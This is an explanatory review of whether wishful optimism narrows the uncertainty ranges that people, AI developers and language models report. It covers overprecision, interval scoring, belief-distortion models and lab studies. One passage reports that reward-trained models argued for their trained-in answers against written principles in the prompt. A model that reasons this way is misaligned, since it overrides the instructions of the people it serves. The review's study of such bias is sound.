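# Does motivated optimism narrow the uncertainty ranges that AI systems and their developers report?

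## What is being asked and how it can be measured

Forecasters often give a range along with their best guess to show how far off the guess might be. Suppose an AI developer estimates that its model will fail a safety test 2% of the time, with a 90% probability that the true failure rate is between 1% and 3%. The 2% is a point estimate and the range is a 90% interval. If the developer made many such forecasts and judged its uncertainty well, about nine in ten of the intervals would contain the true value.

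The developer wants the model to be safe and has money and reputation at stake, which could distort the forecast in two ways. The 2% estimate could be too low, or the range around it could be too narrow. Perhaps the evidence fits anything from 0.5% to 6%, and the developer has no good reason to rule most of that out. A forecast can have either fault without the other. The question is whether the two occur together, so that people and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) that lean towards the answer they would like also report narrower ranges than they otherwise would. Compression here means that extra narrowing. It matters to anyone who relies on the forecast, because a customer given a low estimate can still see the danger at the top of an honestly wide range, but not if the range has shrunk too.

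### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, ability or chance of success, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is thinking too well of oneself compared with others, like a student who thinks she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of one's beliefs, whatever they are. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, they are overprecise, even though those twenty underestimated their scores.

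The developer overestimates the model's safety if it sets the failure rate too low, and is overprecise if it gives a range, such as 1% to 3%, that is too narrow. Overplacement would be a mistaken claim to be safer than competitors, and it plays little part in what follows. People also forecast things they don't influence, such as prices and elections, so the broader term "optimistic bias" is useful for point estimates that are systematically too favourable.

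Moore and Healy criticized the most popular research design for confounding overestimation with overprecision. By their count, about 74% of studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were that they had answered a particular question correctly. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, for instance, people decided whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. Someone who says 95% on such questions and is right 80% of the time has both overestimated their performance and been too certain, and the two errors can't be separated because both are measured by the same number. Safety claims can have the same problem. If developers say they are 95% sure that their models will pass a test, and the models pass 80% of the time, nobody can tell whether the developers expected too good a score or were too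 sure of a reasonable one.

Asking for more than one number avoids this problem. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes and, before and after each one, spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores. This gives both an expected score and a range. People overestimated their scores by an average of 0.79 questions after hard quizzes and underestimated them by 0.22 after easy ones. Their ranges were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Overall, ranges that held 90.5% of the stated probability contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. People can therefore underestimate their scores and still be overprecise, which is decent evidence that the two errors are separate in practice as well as by definition.

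Checking whether the most optimistic people give the narrowest ranges is a risky way to detect compression, because how much a person knows affects both the centre and the width of their range. Differences in knowledge could easily hide an effect of motive or look like one. On the hard quizzes, people who overestimated more tended to give wider ranges (a correlation of 0.47), which looks like the reverse of compression. On the easy quizzes, wider ranges went with underestimation, almost as strongly (0.45). Moore and Healy explain both results without reference to wishes. People with a poor sense of how a quiz went fall back on the score they expected beforehand, which is too high for a hard quiz and too low for an easy one, and they sensibly give a wide range.

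### How a wrong centre passes for a narrow range

Even when forecasters give full intervals, checking only how often the intervals contain the truth doesn't distinguish an interval that is shifted from one that is too narrow. Suppose the evidence implies a bell-shaped distribution for some quantity, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The correct 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 16.4. If a forecaster who hopes for a high number moves the whole interval up by 10 without changing its width, it contains the truth about 74% of the time. If another forecaster centres the interval correctly but makes it about a third too narrow, it also contains the truth about 74% of the time.

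| 90% interval given | Contains the truth | Truth falls below it | Truth falls above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6 to 116.4 (correct) | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 93.6 to 126.4 (centre too high, width right) | 74% | 26% | under 1% |
| 88.8 to 111.2 (centre right, too narrow) | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| 98.8 to 121.2 (centre too high and too narrow) | 53% | 45% | 2% |

A low hit rate therefore does not prove that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. The hopeful forecaster in this example claimed no more certainty than the evidence allows.

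When a range is centred too high, the true value repeatedly falls below it, whereas a range that is only too narrow misses on both sides. Lopsided misses therefore show that the centre is wrong, but they don't show that the width is right, as the last line of the table illustrates.

With a record of past forecasts, one can also calculate the average error, shift every interval by that amount, and count again how many contain the actual outcome. Shifting the hopeful forecaster's intervals back down by 10 restores 90% coverage. The same correction for the forecaster who was both hopeful and too narrow raises coverage only to 74%, and the remaining shortfall is overprecision. This is about the best anyone can do with historical data, but it assumes that the bias is much the same in every forecast. If people are wildly optimistic about some projects and sober about others, a single correction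 leaves many intervals off-centre, and ranges of adequate width will look too narrow.

Even a clean result of this sort would show only overprecision, and people are overprecise even about matters in which they have no stake. Moore and Healy give the length of the Nile as an example of the usual question, and in the older studies they cite, 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time. Compression is the additional narrowing that occurs when people hope for a particular answer.

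### Width, coverage and the Winkler score

Width is the upper bound minus the lower bound, so two percentage points for the developer. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For N forecasts with lower bounds l, upper bounds u and true values y:

Coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N

Coverage can only be measured across many forecasts. If the model fails 4% of the time, the developer's range has missed, but about one in ten well-calibrated 90% ranges also misses, so a single miss is only weak evidence that the range was too narrow.

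A forecaster can also get perfect coverage by being useless. A range of 0% to 100% never misses. For this reason Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of language models on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions, report coverage together with a score that the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972. (They found some models whose intervals were wide and missed anyway, a fault that coverage alone would not distinguish from narrowness.) For a single interval the Winkler score is

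S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval)

where α is the share of misses the forecaster allows for. A 90% interval has α = 0.1, which makes the multiplier 20. Low scores are better. If the true failure rate is 4%, the developer's range of 1% to 3% scores 2 for its width plus 20 × 1 for missing by a point, or 22 altogether. A range of 0.5% to 4.5% would have scored 4. Had the true rate been 2.5%, the developer would have done better with 2 against 4. The multiplier strikes the balance so that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the interval they really believe, with 5% of their probability left over at each end. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

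The Winkler score is a good way to choose between forecasters, but a poor way to find out what is wrong with one, because it combines errors in an interval's centre and width. The developer could also have lowered that score of 22 to 2 by giving a range of 3% to 5%, which is as narrow as before. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025), a paper on estimating the severity of natural extremes, adopts the score because it captures the combined effect of centring and interval calibration, and reports the error of the point estimate separately. That combination is a problem when the question is whether optimism narrows the range. In the bell-curve example, the correct interval scores 41 on average. Moving its centre up by 10 raises the average score to 64, but so does keeping the correct centre and narrowing the interval to plus or minus 7.9, less than half the correct width.

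Width therefore needs to be examined directly, but it is hard to compare across questions of different scales. An interval two percentage points wide is large relative to a failure rate of 2% but small relative to one of 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko compute the Winkler score on logarithms so that questions about millions do not dominate questions about percentages. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which tests models' intervals on estimation questions, does the same. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) divides the width by the size of the point estimate.

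The choice between measuring width in percentage points and as a fraction of the estimate matters a good deal when optimism has moved the estimate. Ten failures in 500 trials give an estimate of 2%, with a 90% range of roughly 1% to 3%. Twenty failures in 500 give 4%, with a range of roughly 2.6% to 5.4%. Optimism plays no part in either calculation, yet the first range is more than a quarter narrower in percentage points and wider as a fraction of its estimate. A developer persuaded to lower an estimate from 4% to 2% would report a narrower range in percentage points for this reason alone, because rates near zero leave less room for chance variation. A claim that optimism compressed the range needs evidence that the range is narrower than the change in the estimate would explain.

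### What "motivated" means for people and for models

Economists such as Benabou and Tirole (2016, *Mindful Economics*) describe motivated beliefs as ones that people hold partly because they value holding them. It is hard to show that a particular belief is motivated. Krizan and Windschitl (2007, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*) reviewed the experiments on wishful forecasting and insisted that optimism alone is no evidence of it. For example, people may underrate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it, and a roulette player may expect the desired number because they mistakenly think it is "due".

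Evidence that people tend to expect what they want is also not enough to show motivated optimism. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but what people had heard about the candidates could also have shaped both their votes and their forecasts. Some may have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore counted only experiments in which researchers varied which outcome was desirable.

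They also left out cases where forecasters had real control over the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to raise her expectations. This exclusion makes it harder to study AI developers, who can keep retraining a model until it passes. Their optimistic forecast about next year's model may be partly a statement of intent. To measure bias, researchers have to ask about a finished model and a fixed test.

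What people say they expect can also differ from what they believe. Krizan and Windschitl quote the psychologist Julian Rotter's 1954 objection that making an outcome attractive may only make people readier to *say* that they expect it. The form of the question seems to matter. Across twelve samples in which people predicted the result of a card draw or similar game, the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when it was desirable. Across nine samples in which people gave a probability or a confidence rating instead, the average effect was practically zero. A published safety estimate could reflect sincere optimism or marketing. Either would mislead a reader who took the range at face value, but paying for accuracy is a more promising remedy for marketing than for sincere optimism.

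A language model's optimism counts as motivated if, with the evidence unchanged, its error shifts towards whichever outcome the instructions make preferable or its training rewarded. This can be tested by observing behaviour alone, so it doesn't matter that the model may have no wishes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for what such systems have. Something like motivated optimism does occur in models' reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models trained by reward towards one kind of answer later argued for it against written principles in the prompt, whichever direction the training had taken.

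A model can be optimistic because of its training data, without any motive. Suppose a model predicts that software projects will finish on time because the web has many launch announcements and few reports of cancellations. Its forecasts may be badly wrong, but its optimism is not motivated, because it would give the same forecast to a client who stood to profit from a delay.

It also matters whose preference is at stake. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting bias, prompts the model to act as an outside observer and estimate the probability of an outcome, regardless of whether it would be good or bad for the people involved. Overestimating the probability of good outcomes there would be optimism on behalf of strangers, which need not carry over to a model predicting whether its own code will work. The model also answers with one whole number from 0 to 100, so the test provides no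 uncertainty range whose width could be measured.

### What a decisive test would need

The best template for measuring motivated optimism is an experiment with wheat prices. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students the same set of price charts and asked them to predict a later price for each. Half the sessions consisted of "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and half of "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted significantly higher prices than Bakers did, and raising the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the gap. Any error from ignorance or a habit of extrapolating trends would have been in the same direction for both groups, so it can't explain the gap.

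This is strong evidence that a stake can move the centre of a forecast. It is much weaker evidence about the width of the uncertainty range, because the students rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and gave no intervals. The results for confidence were also mixed, since the bias was larger on charts that people found more uncertain but also larger among people who were generally more confident.

Mayraz had no neutral group either. This mattered little for his purpose, but a test for compression needs one. If wanting a high price narrows the range, wanting a low price presumably narrows it too. Farmers and Bakers would then give equally narrow ranges around different centres, and comparing them would show no difference in width. Detecting the narrowing would require comparing both groups with people who have no stake in the price.

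An experiment could settle the question for the developer's safety test by giving the same test records to three randomly chosen groups. One group earns a bonus if the failure rate turns out low, another earns a bonus if it turns out high, and the third gets a flat fee. All three are also paid for accuracy, and everyone gives a point estimate and a 90% interval for the failure rate. If the estimates follow the bonuses, the bias is motivated. If both bonus groups also give narrower intervals than the flat-fee group, by more than the intervals' different centres explain, that is compression, unless the bonus groups studied the records more carefully and know more. If they do know more, their intervals should contain the true failure rate as often as the flat-fee group's, once each group's average error is removed.

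To run the same test on a language model, a researcher would keep the evidence fixed and change only which result the instructions or training favour. A model can give a different interval each time it gets the same question, so the comparison needs many runs. *LLMs are Overconfident* treats the average over such runs as the model's real belief. The wording that creates the preference must also not add evidence. For example, telling a model that it wrote a program gives it a stake in the program, but may also give it evidence about the program's quality.

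A test therefore needs to hold the evidence fixed, reverse the preferred outcome, include a neutral control, and compare the widths of the ranges directly. The last step is the easiest to skip, because a shifted estimate can be mistaken for evidence of greater certainty. Optimism could increase certainty, as in Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao's (2026) model of financial analysts, whose wishful thinking affects how precise they believe their information to be. But a forecaster can also be optimistic and still report a range wide enough to include bad outcomes, so the two cases can be distinguished only by comparing widths.

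## When wishful belief should narrow an interval, and when it should not

Economists have modeled how wishes might distort beliefs, mostly to explain why people gamble, save too little or enter crowded markets. They rarely discuss the width of an uncertainty range, but it follows from their equations. Whether the range narrows depends on what the forecaster stands to gain, and the simplest version of the theory predicts no narrowing.

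### Choosing a belief and paying for it

In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones. Someone free to believe anything would therefore expect the best. Evidence limits this optimism, because a belief becomes harder to maintain the further it departs from what an objective observer would conclude.

Let p(x) be the probability that the evidence gives to outcome x, q(x) the probability the person comes to believe, and u(x) how much the person would like x to happen. The person picks q to maximize

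(average of u(x) under q) − θ × Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

The sum is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the belief matches the evidence and grows as the two separate. The number θ is the price of self-deception, so a large θ keeps people close to the evidence. (Caplin and Leahy use θ for the inverse of this price.) At the best choice of q, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, which means that u(x) − θ ln[q(x)/p(x)] has the same value for every x. Rearranging gives

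q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(u(x)/θ)

The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows with its appeal, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If success is better than failure by 2θ, this multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, so a 50% chance becomes 88% and a 5% chance becomes 28%. A 95% chance rises only to 99%, and an impossible outcome stays impossible.

The formula doesn't require anyone to choose beliefs deliberately. Mayraz derives the same equation by supposing that judgements of what is desirable influence judgements of what is likely. A separate paper, Mayraz (2011), extends the theory to pessimists, who give desirable outcomes too little probability. The formula also describes the ideal result of a common way of training language models, in which the model is rewarded for its answers and penalised for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured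 by relative entropy. In that case, though, q is a distribution over the answers a model gives, not the range it reports in any one answer.

### Stakes in proportion to the outcome

Take the bell curve from the previous section, with mean μ = 100 and standard deviation σ = 10, and a forecaster for whom every extra unit is worth the same, so that u(x) = x. Apart from constants, the logarithm of q is

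−(x − μ)²/2σ² + x/θ

Completing the square turns this into

−(x − μ − σ²/θ)²/2σ²

which is the same bell curve moved up by σ²/θ. With θ = 10 the mean moves to 110 and the 90% interval becomes 93.6 to 126.4. This is the hopeful forecaster from before, whose centre was wrong and whose width was right. Mayraz derives the result for the wheat-price experiment, where pay rose or fell by a fixed amount for each £1,000 on the price.

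The shift is also proportional to the variance, so wishful belief biases forecasts most where the evidence is weakest. With θ still at 10, a forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 overshoots by 2.5, while one with a standard deviation of 20 overshoots by 40. Their 90% intervals contain the truth 86% and 36% of the time, respectively. Across such forecasts, the widest ranges would have the worst bias and the worst coverage, the opposite of the pattern compression would produce.

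The formula partly fits Mayraz's results. It accounts for the larger bias on uncertain charts. It also fits the roughly halved bias in the sessions with half the stakes, although only 26 students took part in those and the data could not rule out that the bias was the same at both stakes. It does not explain why the bias was larger among confident students and among those who thought financial prices were predictable, because in the formula a stronger wish moves the curve without changing its width. Mayraz takes the link between bias and confidence as support for the view that overconfidence is itself a form of wishful thinking. That may be right, but a general tendency to trust one's own hunches would produce the same pattern.

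The unchanged width also depends on the belief being a bell curve. Consider a project whose duration has a mean of 8 months, a standard deviation of 4 and a long tail of possible delays (a gamma distribution with shape 4). A manager for whom each month saved is worth 0.5θ will expect it to take 4 months, with a standard deviation of 2. A contractor paid by the month, for whom each extra month is worth 0.25θ, will expect 16 months, with a standard deviation of 8. When stakes are proportional to the outcome, a belief begins to narrow if the wish pushes it away from its longer tail and to widen if the wish pushes it towards that tail. Optimists about deadlines and costs would therefore tend to give narrower ranges even if wishing had no separate effect on certainty. In this example, though, the range stays the same as a fraction of the estimate.

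### Stakes that level off or accelerate

Most people don't value every unit equally. A team whose model scores well on a safety test may care little about scoring better still, in which case u is concave: it rises, but more and more slowly. A simple version is

u(x)/θ = 0.1(x − 100) − ½ × 0.01(x − 100)²

The 0.1 is the same pull as before and the 0.01 is the curvature. A bell curve's curvature is 1/σ², which is also 0.01 when σ = 10. The two curvatures add up to 0.02, so the new variance is 50 and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 7.1. The mean rises by 0.1/0.02, or 5.

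Mayraz observes that stakes enter the formula exactly as a second piece of evidence would, which makes the reason easier to see. The utility curve above peaks at 110 and then declines, so it only roughly represents someone who always wants more. The forecaster behaves like someone with two equally good measurements, one of 100 and one of 110. Their average is 105, and a second measurement would justify a narrower range, but here the 110 is only what the forecaster wishes were true.

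If u is convex, so that each further gain is worth more than the last, the range widens. A founder with stock options might be in this position. Changing the curvature from 0.01 to −0.005 leaves a total of 0.005, which raises the standard deviation to 14.1 and the mean to 120. The founder's range is much wider than the evidence warrants, yet it contains the truth only 63% of the time because it is in the wrong place. (If the convexity reached 0.01 it would cancel the evidence altogether, and the formula would no longer give a proper belief.)

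Safety tests often have a pass mark, so the stakes are neither concave nor convex throughout. Suppose only passing matters and it is worth 2θ. With the pass mark at 100, the believed chance of passing rises from 50% to 88% and the 90% interval shrinks by about 18%. With the mark at 110, the believed chance rises from 16% to 58% and the interval grows by about 6%, because the forecaster gives serious weight to both a narrow failure and an unlikely success. The same desire to pass could therefore lead a developer to report too narrow a range for an easier test and too wide a range for a harder one.

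People can also want to be right. Caplin and Leahy work through a case in which someone names a best guess and is happier the closer the truth lies to it. The person's belief stays centred on the evidence but concentrates around the guess, so the intervals are too narrow. This narrowing doesn't require optimism, since it would affect a forecaster who didn't care which outcome occurred. Mayraz points out that an accuracy bonus creates the same temptation, because people who expect to collect the bonus enjoy feeling sure. Mayraz then derives how much bias people would choose under a rival theory, but assumes for simplicity that the width stays fixed, so the result can't be used as that theory's prediction about width.

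### Leaving out the bad scenarios

Relative entropy heavily penalizes removing the last bit of probability from an outcome, so the people in these examples never rule out a possibility completely, though real forecasters sometimes do. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, replace relative entropy with a wide family of penalties and show that some of them let people give bad outcomes zero probability. In one of their examples, a good outcome is worth 4 and a bad one 0, and the evidence makes them equally likely. The person gives the good outcome a 98% probability under relative entropy with a penalty weight of 1, but is certain of it under a penalty based on squared differences.

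The choice of penalty matters even for the bell curve with proportional stakes. A squared-difference penalty that lets the mean rise by about 5 also cuts the standard deviation from 10 to about 9. The result that a wish moves the range without narrowing it therefore depends partly on a penalty that Caplin and Leahy chose for mathematical convenience.

Burgh and Melo's *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) presents the starkest version. In it, people can raise the probability of any outcome without penalty up to a fixed multiple of its original value, but no further. They do best by assigning zero probability to the worst outcomes and scaling up the rest in proportion. The share of probability they remove measures how optimistic they are.

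Suppose a forecaster whose uncertainty follows a bell curve ignores every scenario worse than half a standard deviation below the mean. This removes 30.9% of the probability and scales up the remaining 69.1% by a factor of 1.45 so that it totals 100%. The mean rises by 0.51σ. The new 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of what remains and runs from 0.40σ below the original mean to 1.82σ above it, which makes it about a third narrower than the correct interval. It contains the truth 0.9 × 69.1%, or 62%, of the time. Correcting for the average error, as the previous section described, would raise this only to 72%.

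The table puts these forecasters side by side, all with the same evidence.

| Forecaster | Mean | 90% interval | Width | Contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wish | 100 | 83.6 to 116.4 | 32.9 | 90% |
| Proportional stakes | 110 | 93.6 to 126.4 | 32.9 | 74% |
| Stakes that level off | 105 | 93.4 to 116.6 | 23.3 | 70% |
| Stakes that accelerate | 120 | 96.7 to 143.3 | 46.5 | 63% |
| Worst scenarios ignored | 105 | 96.0 to 118.2 | 22.2 | 62% |

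Ignoring scenarios is probably the most plausible way for someone judging an AI system to end up with a narrower interval, and it needn't involve a wish. A developer may leave out a type of failure because nobody has seen it yet. The forecast would look as optimistic and as narrow as a wishful one, but it would stay that way even if the developer were paid to find the system unsafe.

### Narrowing near the ends of a scale

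The narrowing of ranges for failure rates near zero, and likewise for success rates near 100%, can be calculated. Statisticians usually describe beliefs about such quantities with a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, whose sum works roughly like the number of past trials the belief rests on. If the mean is m and the parameters sum to 20, the standard deviation is

√[m(1 − m)/21]

This spread is 0.10 at a mean of 0.7 and 0.065 at a mean of 0.9. If wishful thinking raises a forecaster's estimate of a success rate from 70% to 90%, she will report a range about a third narrower while claiming no more evidence than before. Pessimism that lowers an estimate from 30% to 10% narrows the range by exactly as much, while a drop from 70% to 50% widens it slightly. The change in width depends on where the estimate starts and ends, so an arithmetic mistake that moved the estimate in the same way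 would have the same effect.

A researcher can correct for this by calculating how much evidence a reported belief implies. A belief with mean m and standard deviation s implies m(1 − m)/s² − 1 trials. Both of the forecaster's beliefs, at 70% and at 90%, imply 20 trials. If she had reported 90% with a standard deviation of 0.045, her belief would have implied about 43 trials, and the extra certainty would need an explanation other than the higher mean.

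### Narrow ranges without any wish

*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, by Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), offers an explanation of ordinary overprecision that doesn't depend on what people want and involves only one error in reasoning. Asked for the population of Burma, people recall a few similar countries whose populations they know. Their error is to report the spread of that small sample as though it were the spread of all such countries.

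Small samples usually miss the extremes, so their spread is too small, and they are often off-centre. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports that the middle half of a sample of four covers about 39% of a bell-shaped population if the sample is centred correctly, and 34% once the centre is allowed to vary. With three remembered countries, even a "100%" interval, which runs from the lowest value to the highest, contains the target only half the time. If the three remembered values and the unknown one come from the same population, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the unknown value falls outside the other three with probability 2/4. By the same reasoning, a person would need to recall 19 cases for the range from lowest to highest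 to be a fair 90% interval.

The theory predicts that people should do much better when someone else supplies the interval and they only judge its probability, because the proportion of a small sample that falls inside a given interval is close to unbiased. Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Half produced intervals for the populations of countries, and the other half judged how likely those same intervals were to be right. The judges were overconfident by only about 10 percentage points, far less than the producers. When the judges then produced their own intervals, they became about as overconfident as the first group. In four later experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that a model in which people draw a few cases from memory when asked predicted participants' guesses better than one in which they store the whole distribution. Participants sometimes guessed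 values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely.

People may report too little spread even when they don't need to rely on memory. In an auction experiment by Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), participants reported beliefs that were more concentrated than the distribution they had been told about. *LLMs are Overconfident* proposes a related idea for language models, the "perception tunnel", which a later section discusses.

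A wish could still narrow a range by affecting what a developer remembers. If successes come to mind more easily than failures, a developer who thinks of four past projects will recall a sample that is too small and too favourable. The small sample would narrow anyone's range, so only the extra narrowing from leaving out the failures would count as compression.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

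A reader can't tell from a single interval what produced it. For example, *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) uses a cost function with a separate weight, Λ, on the evidence, which makes the resulting belief proportional to p(x)^Λ · exp(u(x)/θ). Setting Λ = 2 counts the same evidence twice, which halves the variance of a bell curve whether or not the forecaster prefers any outcome. With Λ = 2, proportional stakes and θ = 10, the belief has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 7.1, the same as for the forecaster whose stakes level off.

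Removing the stakes distinguishes double counting from wishful belief. Without stakes, someone who counts the evidence twice still reports a standard deviation of 7.1, while someone whose interval was narrowed by wishful belief goes back to 10. The previous section's experiment includes a flat-fee group for this reason.

Reversing which outcome people want shows how wishful belief affects an interval's width as well as its bias. With skewed evidence, the reversal should turn narrowing into widening, as it did for the manager and the contractor. Researchers who studied only project deadlines, and only people who wanted them met, could easily mistake the narrowing for a general effect of optimism on certainty.

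The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the width of people's ranges depends on how their bonus rises with the outcome. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same roughly bell-shaped evidence and paying one group in proportion to the outcome, a second on a scale that levels off, and a third on a scale that accelerates. If beliefs follow the relative-entropy formula, the first group's ranges should stay the same, the second's should narrow, and the third's should widen. If every group's ranges narrowed by the same amount, the formula would be wrong about width even if it was right about bias. The bonuses would have to be large enough to matter, since a few pounds more or less is worth about the same to a student whatever the scale.

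Forecasters who ignore bad scenarios and forecasters whose stakes level off have nearly the same 90% intervals in the table, so they are hard to distinguish. Asking for a 99% interval as well would help. Moving from 90% to 99% lowers the bottom of the interval from 93.4 to 86.8 when stakes level off, because the forecaster still thinks bad outcomes are possible, but only from 96.0 to 95.1 when the worst scenarios are missing. If the pessimistic bound of a safety estimate hardly moves as the requested certainty rises, that would be a fairly good sign that its author has stopped considering anything worse.

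## Laboratory studies of optimism and interval width in people

Few psychologists have both changed which outcome people want and measured the width of their uncertainty ranges. Some have compared the ranges of more and less optimistic people, which can't show what causes any difference in width. Others have changed what people want, usually by offering a prize, but asked only for a prediction or a probability.

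### Do optimists give narrower ranges?

The most direct comparison comes from three studies of French university students. Hilton, Régner and colleagues (2011), in *Do positive illusions predict overconfidence in judgment?*, asked ten general-knowledge questions about quantities such as Martin Luther King's age at death and the length of the Nile. For each question, students gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Two weeks later, they did the same for ten similar questions.

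In the first study, 291 students missed 78% of the King questions and 62% of the Einstein questions, far more than the intended 10%. Students who missed many in one set tended to miss many in the other (a correlation of 0.37), so overprecision depends partly on the person. Overprecision was almost uncorrelated with optimism, which the researchers measured with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best" (−0.09 and −0.08), and with self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with difficulties (−0.04 and 0.05). On average, the students thought they had done worse than their classmates.

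The second study, of 221 students, added more measures of positive illusions, or flattering beliefs about oneself. Students judged whether good and bad events, such as living past 80 or developing cancer, were more likely to happen to them than to their peers. They also compared their academic abilities with other students' and rated how much academic success depends on one's own efforts. Most of these beliefs were correlated with one another. Optimism and self-efficacy, for example, had a correlation of 0.49. But a combined score for positive illusions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with the share of questions missed.

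A range can miss the true answer because it is off-centre rather than too narrow, so Hilton and colleagues also measured width. For each question they ranked the students from narrowest range to widest, then added up each student's ranks. Width was also a stable habit, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets. The table gives the correlations between width and each positive illusion, along with results from a third study, in which 93 students also answered some questions with probabilities.

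| Belief about oneself | Width, King set (221 students) | Width, Einstein set (221 students) | Width, third study (93 students) | Average stated probability, third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General optimism | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Better prospects than one's peers | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Better academic abilities than others | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
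| Control over academic success | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.15 |

The fifteen correlations in the three width columns scatter around zero, and none is statistically significant. If optimists gave narrower ranges, these correlations would be mostly negative.

These null results rule out a strong link but not a weak one. With 221 students, the correlation of 0.08 between positive illusions and misses has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.21. If the true correlation were 0.2, a student one standard deviation above average in positive illusions would miss about four more questions in a hundred than the average student, who misses 65 to 75. A study would need nearly 800 people to reliably detect a correlation of 0.1.

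Differences in knowledge could also hide a link between optimism and interval width. In the third study, students who rated their academic abilities highly missed fewer answers (−0.27), perhaps because some of them were right about their abilities. If they did know more, they could have justifiably given narrower ranges, but they didn't.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Overconfidence is universal?*, a study of 319 people from four populations, reports that overprecision was unrelated to self-esteem (a correlation of 0.03) and to "false uniqueness", an inflated sense of how unusual one is (0.00). People who placed themselves too high relative to others did claim slightly more precision (0.15), but that link disappeared on the paper's measure of "true overplacement".

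### The same questions as probabilities

The last column of the table looks different from the others. In the third study, students answered one set of twenty questions with 90% ranges and the other set with probabilities. About half gave ranges for the King questions and probabilities for the Einstein questions, and the rest did the reverse. A typical probability question was "Was Einstein older than 69 when he died?" Students answered yes or no, then gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right.

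The students' 90% ranges contained the truth only 22% of the time, a shortfall of 68 percentage points. On the probability questions, their average stated probability was only 13 points above their share of correct answers. Yet the combined score for positive illusions was more strongly correlated with overconfidence on these easier-looking questions (0.21) than on the ranges (−0.07).

The evidence for this split is fairly weak. Hilton and colleagues didn't test whether the two correlations differ from each other, and a standard test for comparing correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.05. None of the five beliefs individually had a significant correlation with overconfidence on the probability questions. The range questions also gave a noisier score (a reliability of about 0.6, against nearly 0.9 for the probability questions), and noise weakens correlations. But noise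 of that size would only reduce a correlation of 0.21 to about 0.18, so it can't fully explain the split.

There is good reason to expect positive illusions to affect stated probabilities more than ranges. "How likely is it that you are right?" is partly a question about oneself, so people who think well of themselves will tend to give a higher number, whereas a range for Einstein's age at death is an estimate about someone else. This fits Moore and Healy's criticism that the probability format mixes overestimation with overprecision, and the students' answers seem to contain both. Their stated probabilities depended about equally on their positive illusions (a standardized coefficient of 0.31) and on how narrow their ranges were on the other set of questions (0.30).

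The naïve sampling theory from the previous section suggests a complementary reason. If the width of a range depends on how many examples a person can recall, a high opinion of oneself needn't affect it. Hilton and colleagues cite a finding that people with more working memory, who can presumably hold more examples in mind, give better-calibrated ranges.

A similar split appears when people give ranges for their own performance. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) had 242 people identify ten badly blurred images, estimate their score, and express their certainty about that estimate in several ways. Participants also answered questions such as how likely they were to win a prize for guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar. Those who thought they were more likely to win such contests rated themselves more certain of their score (0.24) and bet more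 money on it (0.15), but their 90% intervals were not significantly narrower.

Four measures of people's certainty (a rating scale, a bet, a 90% interval and a full set of probabilities) were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.11. When Li and colleagues simulated people who had coherent beliefs and reported them with as much random noise as the real participants, the average correlation was 0.46. Among 163 basketball fans who predicted the winning margin of a game, the width of their intervals was unrelated to the size of their bets (a correlation of −0.03). The researchers concluded that most people put together a rough answer to whichever question they get, rather than consulting a settled belief about their uncertainty.

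Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, also found that results depended on format. Older people claimed more precision when they gave probabilities, but not when they gave confidence intervals.

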